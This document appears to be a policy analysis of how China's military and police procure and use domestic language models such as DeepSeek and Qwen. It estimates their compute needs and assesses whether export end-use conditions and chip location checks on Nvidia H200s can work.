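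- Hacking. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network, that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- Propaganda. Another unit asked for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" systems.
- Medical work. A notice of 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check patients' records.

IANS took its examples from a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committees also found a cyber-range notice, dated 10 July, with the same two phrases about attack and penetration. This notice may be a second attempt to buy the Anhui system, in which case adding up notices would count one project twice.

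Public notices are a skewed sample in other ways. The PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off a public website, so the data probably overstate the share of routine work such as medical records. On the other hand, DeepSeek was very fashionable in 2025, and some officers may have added its name to projects they already wanted to fund. The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

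A senior engineer at the Shenyang institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the team was using DeepSeek in its research. Cheung and Lau also describe sceptical military researchers, who complain of unstable delays, tests too small to support firm conclusions, and "over-aggressive target assignments". Some of the enthusiasm rests on mistakes. Researchers at an artillery academy described V3 as more compact than R1, but both have 671 billion parameters. Another paper suggested that DeepSeek's model was small enough for drones, but storing it at one byte per parameter would take five H200s. A drone could carry only one of the much smaller distilled versions.

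### Police

The evidence on policing is weaker because there seems to be no comparable count of police tenders. Cheung and Lau rely mainly on articles in Chinese police journals. These describe pilots in which DeepSeek combines case data, drafts incident reports and advises officers on patrol. Cheung and Lau say police mostly use it for drafting and other basic tasks. This is plausible, but the book they cite for it came out in early 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1.

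They also describe DeepSeek as part of video systems that analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. A text model cannot analyse video on its own, so other software probably turns the footage into descriptions or alerts, and DeepSeek summarises them or answers officers' questions about them.

### Sale, download or contractor

A military unit can buy a model from its developer, download published parameters and run them itself, or pay a contractor to build a system on them.

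Evidence of direct sales is thin. The White House memo accused Alibaba of providing AI services to the PLA, but the supporting evidence is not public. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what was discussed. The visits are still suggestive, because the unit could have run Zhipu's open models without going there. It might have wanted an unreleased version or help with training, or the visits might have had nothing to do with models.

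Several of the notices are better explained by the military downloading the models. In October 2024 it wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where staff could adapt them. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection. Such a system sends nothing back to the developer, who may not know it exists. American companies use Chinese models in a similar way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States and had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

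Contractors probably do much of the work of installing these models. Cheung and Lau examined contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and found that private companies won most of them. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a private firm that may work on classified projects. It builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips.

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages military use of Chinese models. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that state-owned defence firms still lead in military AI, but that newer private suppliers play a substantial part. Of 338 winners of AI-related contracts, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. Private ownership is therefore poor evidence that a company does no military work. The policy concerns companies, however, and a military unit can use a downloaded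 model without its developer's help.

A developer's state ties are a poor guide to how often the military seeks its models. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders in 2025, yet Reuters found a dozen tenders that named it and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, although Alibaba has far more public-sector business. The May 2026 project included Moonshot and MiniMax but left out Zhipu, the developer with the alleged link to military intelligence. Military buyers seem to choose models for the same reasons as everyone else, such as quality, price and reputation. But a unit with a private channel to a developer has less need to advertise, so close ties might show up less often in public notices.

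Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is a closed model that outsiders cannot download, so a military unit that wanted to run it on an isolated network would need Alibaba's cooperation. If more Chinese developers close their best models, the military's access to them will depend more on its relations with those developers.

### What the army would use chips for

A military office assistant needs surprisingly few chips. Suppose 100,000 staff each process 50,000 tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the daily total is

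$$100{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 2 \times 49 \text{ billion} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H200 running at 10% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, so 60 of them would be enough on average, and perhaps a few hundred would be needed at busy times.

Surveillance could need many more chips. If a city's police fed one frame per second from each of 100,000 cameras to a small model with 3 billion active parameters, and each frame took 500 tokens, they would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP every second, or nearly 900 H200s running at 35% of their rated speed. Specialised software can recognise faces and number plates with far less computing power, but it can't answer open-ended questions about what people in the footage are doing.

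Training a specialised version of an existing model also takes fairly little compute. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. Full training ordinarily takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, so the laboratory may well have wanted to retrain the model rather than just run it. One pass through a billion tokens would take less than a day. "DeepSeek-70B" is presumably the version that DeepSeek made by training an open model from the American company Meta on R1's outputs.

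Specialised training can also use closed American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The third use is simulation, which does not always involve AI. Engineers who simulate airflow around a missile usually need 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for language models. The H200 is commonly rated at 34 TFLOPS in this format and the newer B300 at only about 1.2, so the argument that Washington is selling China an outdated chip is wrong for this work.

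### Does the army need American chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Some evidence supports him. Wang and Delach say that the alleged backdoors in the H20 were enough to deter its use in critical infrastructure and military modelling. 100 Trust sells the PLA systems based on Huawei's Ascend chips. The needs calculated above are also small relative to Huawei's output. Ten thousand Ascends would be only 0.7% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and Beijing could surely give the army priority.

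Some PLA units clearly want Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware, including one for a server with H20s in July 2025, the same month that Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about backdoors. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the PLA seeks Nvidia's chips as Chinese ones continue to lag (AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026)). The requests don't show how many chips the PLA has, and some are modest. In July 2024 a unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a cluster that also offered V100 or A100 chips. If these were ordinary processor cores, that is about nine large servers for a year.

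Opponents of chip sales also reply that selling H200s to civilian firms frees up Huawei Ascends for the PLA. This would matter if the PLA were short of Ascends, but if it has priority for domestic chips, it would get them anyway and civilian firms would bear the shortage. The argument is stronger for the PLA's laboratories and affiliated universities, which buy small quantities from ordinary suppliers and so benefit when chips become cheaper.

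Chips supplied to civilian firms probably help the PLA most by improving the models it can download. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading laboratories would therefore slow the PLA. That seems right, but the size of the effect depends on the task. A six-month delay makes little difference to a command system that takes years to test, but it could matter a lot in hacking, where a unit can use a new model within days of its release.

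### A blacklisted university's H200s

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001, so it may not buy or rent H200s licensed under the January 2026 rule. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the university bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan. Its cybersecurity school had also signed two seven-month contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

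If each contract covered one server, it provided about 40,700 chip-hours, eight times what DeepSeek used for V3's post-training. The price works out at roughly $1.60 per chip-hour, less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed for an H800, so the university does not seem to have paid much extra for being on the blacklist.

Reuters reviewed 26 such records from 2026, several of them from institutions with close links to the defence industry. The records are good evidence that American chips reach users the US government wants to exclude, but weaker evidence that those users build weapons with them, since the two H200s went to the university's management school. They also do not prove that the January rule's conditions failed. Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by late February, so if the servers rented in January were in China, their chips must have arrived without a licence. The two H200s bought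 in October could have arrived with or without one.

### Can end-use conditions work?

IAPS argues that American exporters cannot control who uses their chips in China or for what purpose. Once the chips are there, an owner can move them or let somebody else use them without the exporter finding out. The exporter also can't make sure that a Chinese cloud company screens its customers, and even perfect screening would not reveal what an approved customer does with the chips. Military-civil fusion makes each of these problems worse, because a customer that looks civilian may have military clients.

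Supporters of licensed sales can fairly answer that the alternative to a licensed chip is often a smuggled one, which carries no conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to list the Chinese companies that will use licensed chips remotely, so officials at least have names to check. A large buyer with 10,000 H200s would also be foolish to risk its future supply for a university contract worth about $65,000. But most small suppliers face no such risk, and Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts went to little-known firms.

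Technical checks might help detect military use, but most don't measure what the computing is for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. Software can already tell AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, at least when the user isn't trying to hide it. But training a model for a hospital looks much like training one for a missile designer. If one job in 1,000 were military, even a classifier that could spot military jobs with 95% accuracy would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. Meters built into chips could count operations but not identify their purpose. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

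Location checks are much closer to use. In the "ping-based" version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes $t$ seconds proves that the chip is within

$$d \le \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ km}$$

A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not respond to a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. Network detours can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. An owner could still cheat by extracting the chip's key and responding from another machine.

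The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may add to the annual defence law, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that the company could verify its chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

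Researchers at CSET concluded that pings combined with a small number of physical inspections would probably work best, but the bill may not result in that combination. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose inspections alone, and that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, when they need to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case support the point.

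Location checks would make it harder to smuggle chips into China through Malaysia, but they would do much less to control licensed H200s, which are supposed to be in China. A check could confirm that a chip was still near Alibaba's data centre while a military institute used it over the internet. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, tells chip owners that the software would not reveal what models they train or what data they process. This protects their privacy, but it also means the software cannot enforce an end-use condition.

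| Check | Chips moved to another site | Army rents the chips | Army runs a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | little effect | works on careful cloud companies | no effect |
| Ping-based location | works over long distances | no effect | no effect |
| Surprise inspections | works where inspectors can go | little effect | no effect |
| Limits on sharing trained models | no effect | no effect | could work |

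In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to stop prohibited users from getting the kind of access that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had gained from DeepSeek. But the PLA could get that access by downloading the model. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop developers from publishing models trained on American chips.

The January rule's limit on sharing model weights might do this for cloud companies. To enforce it, officials would have to know which chips trained which model, and they have struggled to prove that even for V4 and Kimi K3. A developer could also train its open models on other hardware. If the limit worked, the army would have to ask developers for their best models, and the firms' ties to the state would matter much more.
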